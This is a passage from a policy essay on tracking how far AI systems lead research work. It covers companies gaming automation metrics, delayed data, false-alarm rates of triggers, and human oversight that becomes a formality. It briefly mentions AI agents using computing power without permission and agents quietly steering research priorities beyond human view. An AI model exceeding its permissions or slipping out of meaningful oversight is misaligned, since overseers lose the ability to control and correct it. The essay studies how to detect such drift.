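Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public ranking, then released a substantially different version. If a government has promised a review when AI leads half of a company's research, the company could avoid it by having staff give slightly more detailed instructions, so that tasks count as AL3 instead of AL4. The company might also want to exaggerate AI's role to investors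 while understating it to regulators. Sarma and colleagues note that most evidence on automation comes from researchers at AI companies, who have incentives to emphasise how much AI contributes.

Any single figure can be manipulated, so a report should combine several that are hard to disguise together. If a company reported a falling share of AI-led research while its agents waited less for people and used more computing power without permission, it would need to explain the discrepancy. Officials can also cheat by rejecting good advice along with bad, so departments have to track how often they reject each.

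Figures can also arrive late or not at all. If the AI-led share is rising by 4 points a month, a three-month-old figure of 42 per cent could mean the true share is already 54. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They also point out that the most informative data, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code, belong to the companies. A company may be reluctant to share such data if its competitors do not, and may also fear regulation or damage to its reputation. Sarma and colleagues suggest industry commitments, agreements arranged with a government's help, or a trusted consortium that holds the data. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report directly to government, through public safety reports, or both.

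A scenario report could include a rule for missing data: if a company does not report within 30 days of a deadline, the trigger's owner will act as though the company had crossed the trigger. The company would then gain nothing by staying silent. This rule would be too harsh for an emergency order, but it seems reasonable for a review or an inspection.

False alarms are likely even with honest, timely data, because dangerous handoffs are presumably rare. Suppose ten years out of 100 bring a dangerous handoff, and a trigger goes off in nine of those ten but also in 18 of the 90 safe years. Two out of three alarms are then false. If the government waits for a second, independent signpost of the same quality before acting, it gets about eight true alarms and four false ones, but it misses two dangerous years instead of one. It makes sense to require only one signpost for a minor action, such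 as a review, and two for a drastic one, because if a government shut down a company's research over a false alarm, nobody might obey its next order.

The hardest failure to detect is a handoff that leaves every formal approval in place. In Open Frontier, people remain "in the loop" in warfare, but much of target selection takes seconds instead of hours. The office defines being in the loop as keeping meaningful oversight or authority over decisions. It is doubtful that an officer with a few seconds to approve a target has either, but a signpost that recorded only whether a person had approved would show no change.

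Something similar is happening in AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission that its teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". They calculate from OpenAI's reports that OpenAI escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review. When reviewers have too much work to check, they must either approve it unread or pass the review to more AI.

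Planted flaws can expose approvers who do not read what they sign, but they may miss a slower change. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once agents set research priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. AI could then choose the direction even if every proposal were sound and people reviewed each one carefully. To test for this, a company or ministry could ask a small team to draw up its priorities once a year without using AI, then compare them with the priorities in force. A large difference would give leaders a reason to check whether people or AI had chosen the current priorities, though it would not show which list was better.
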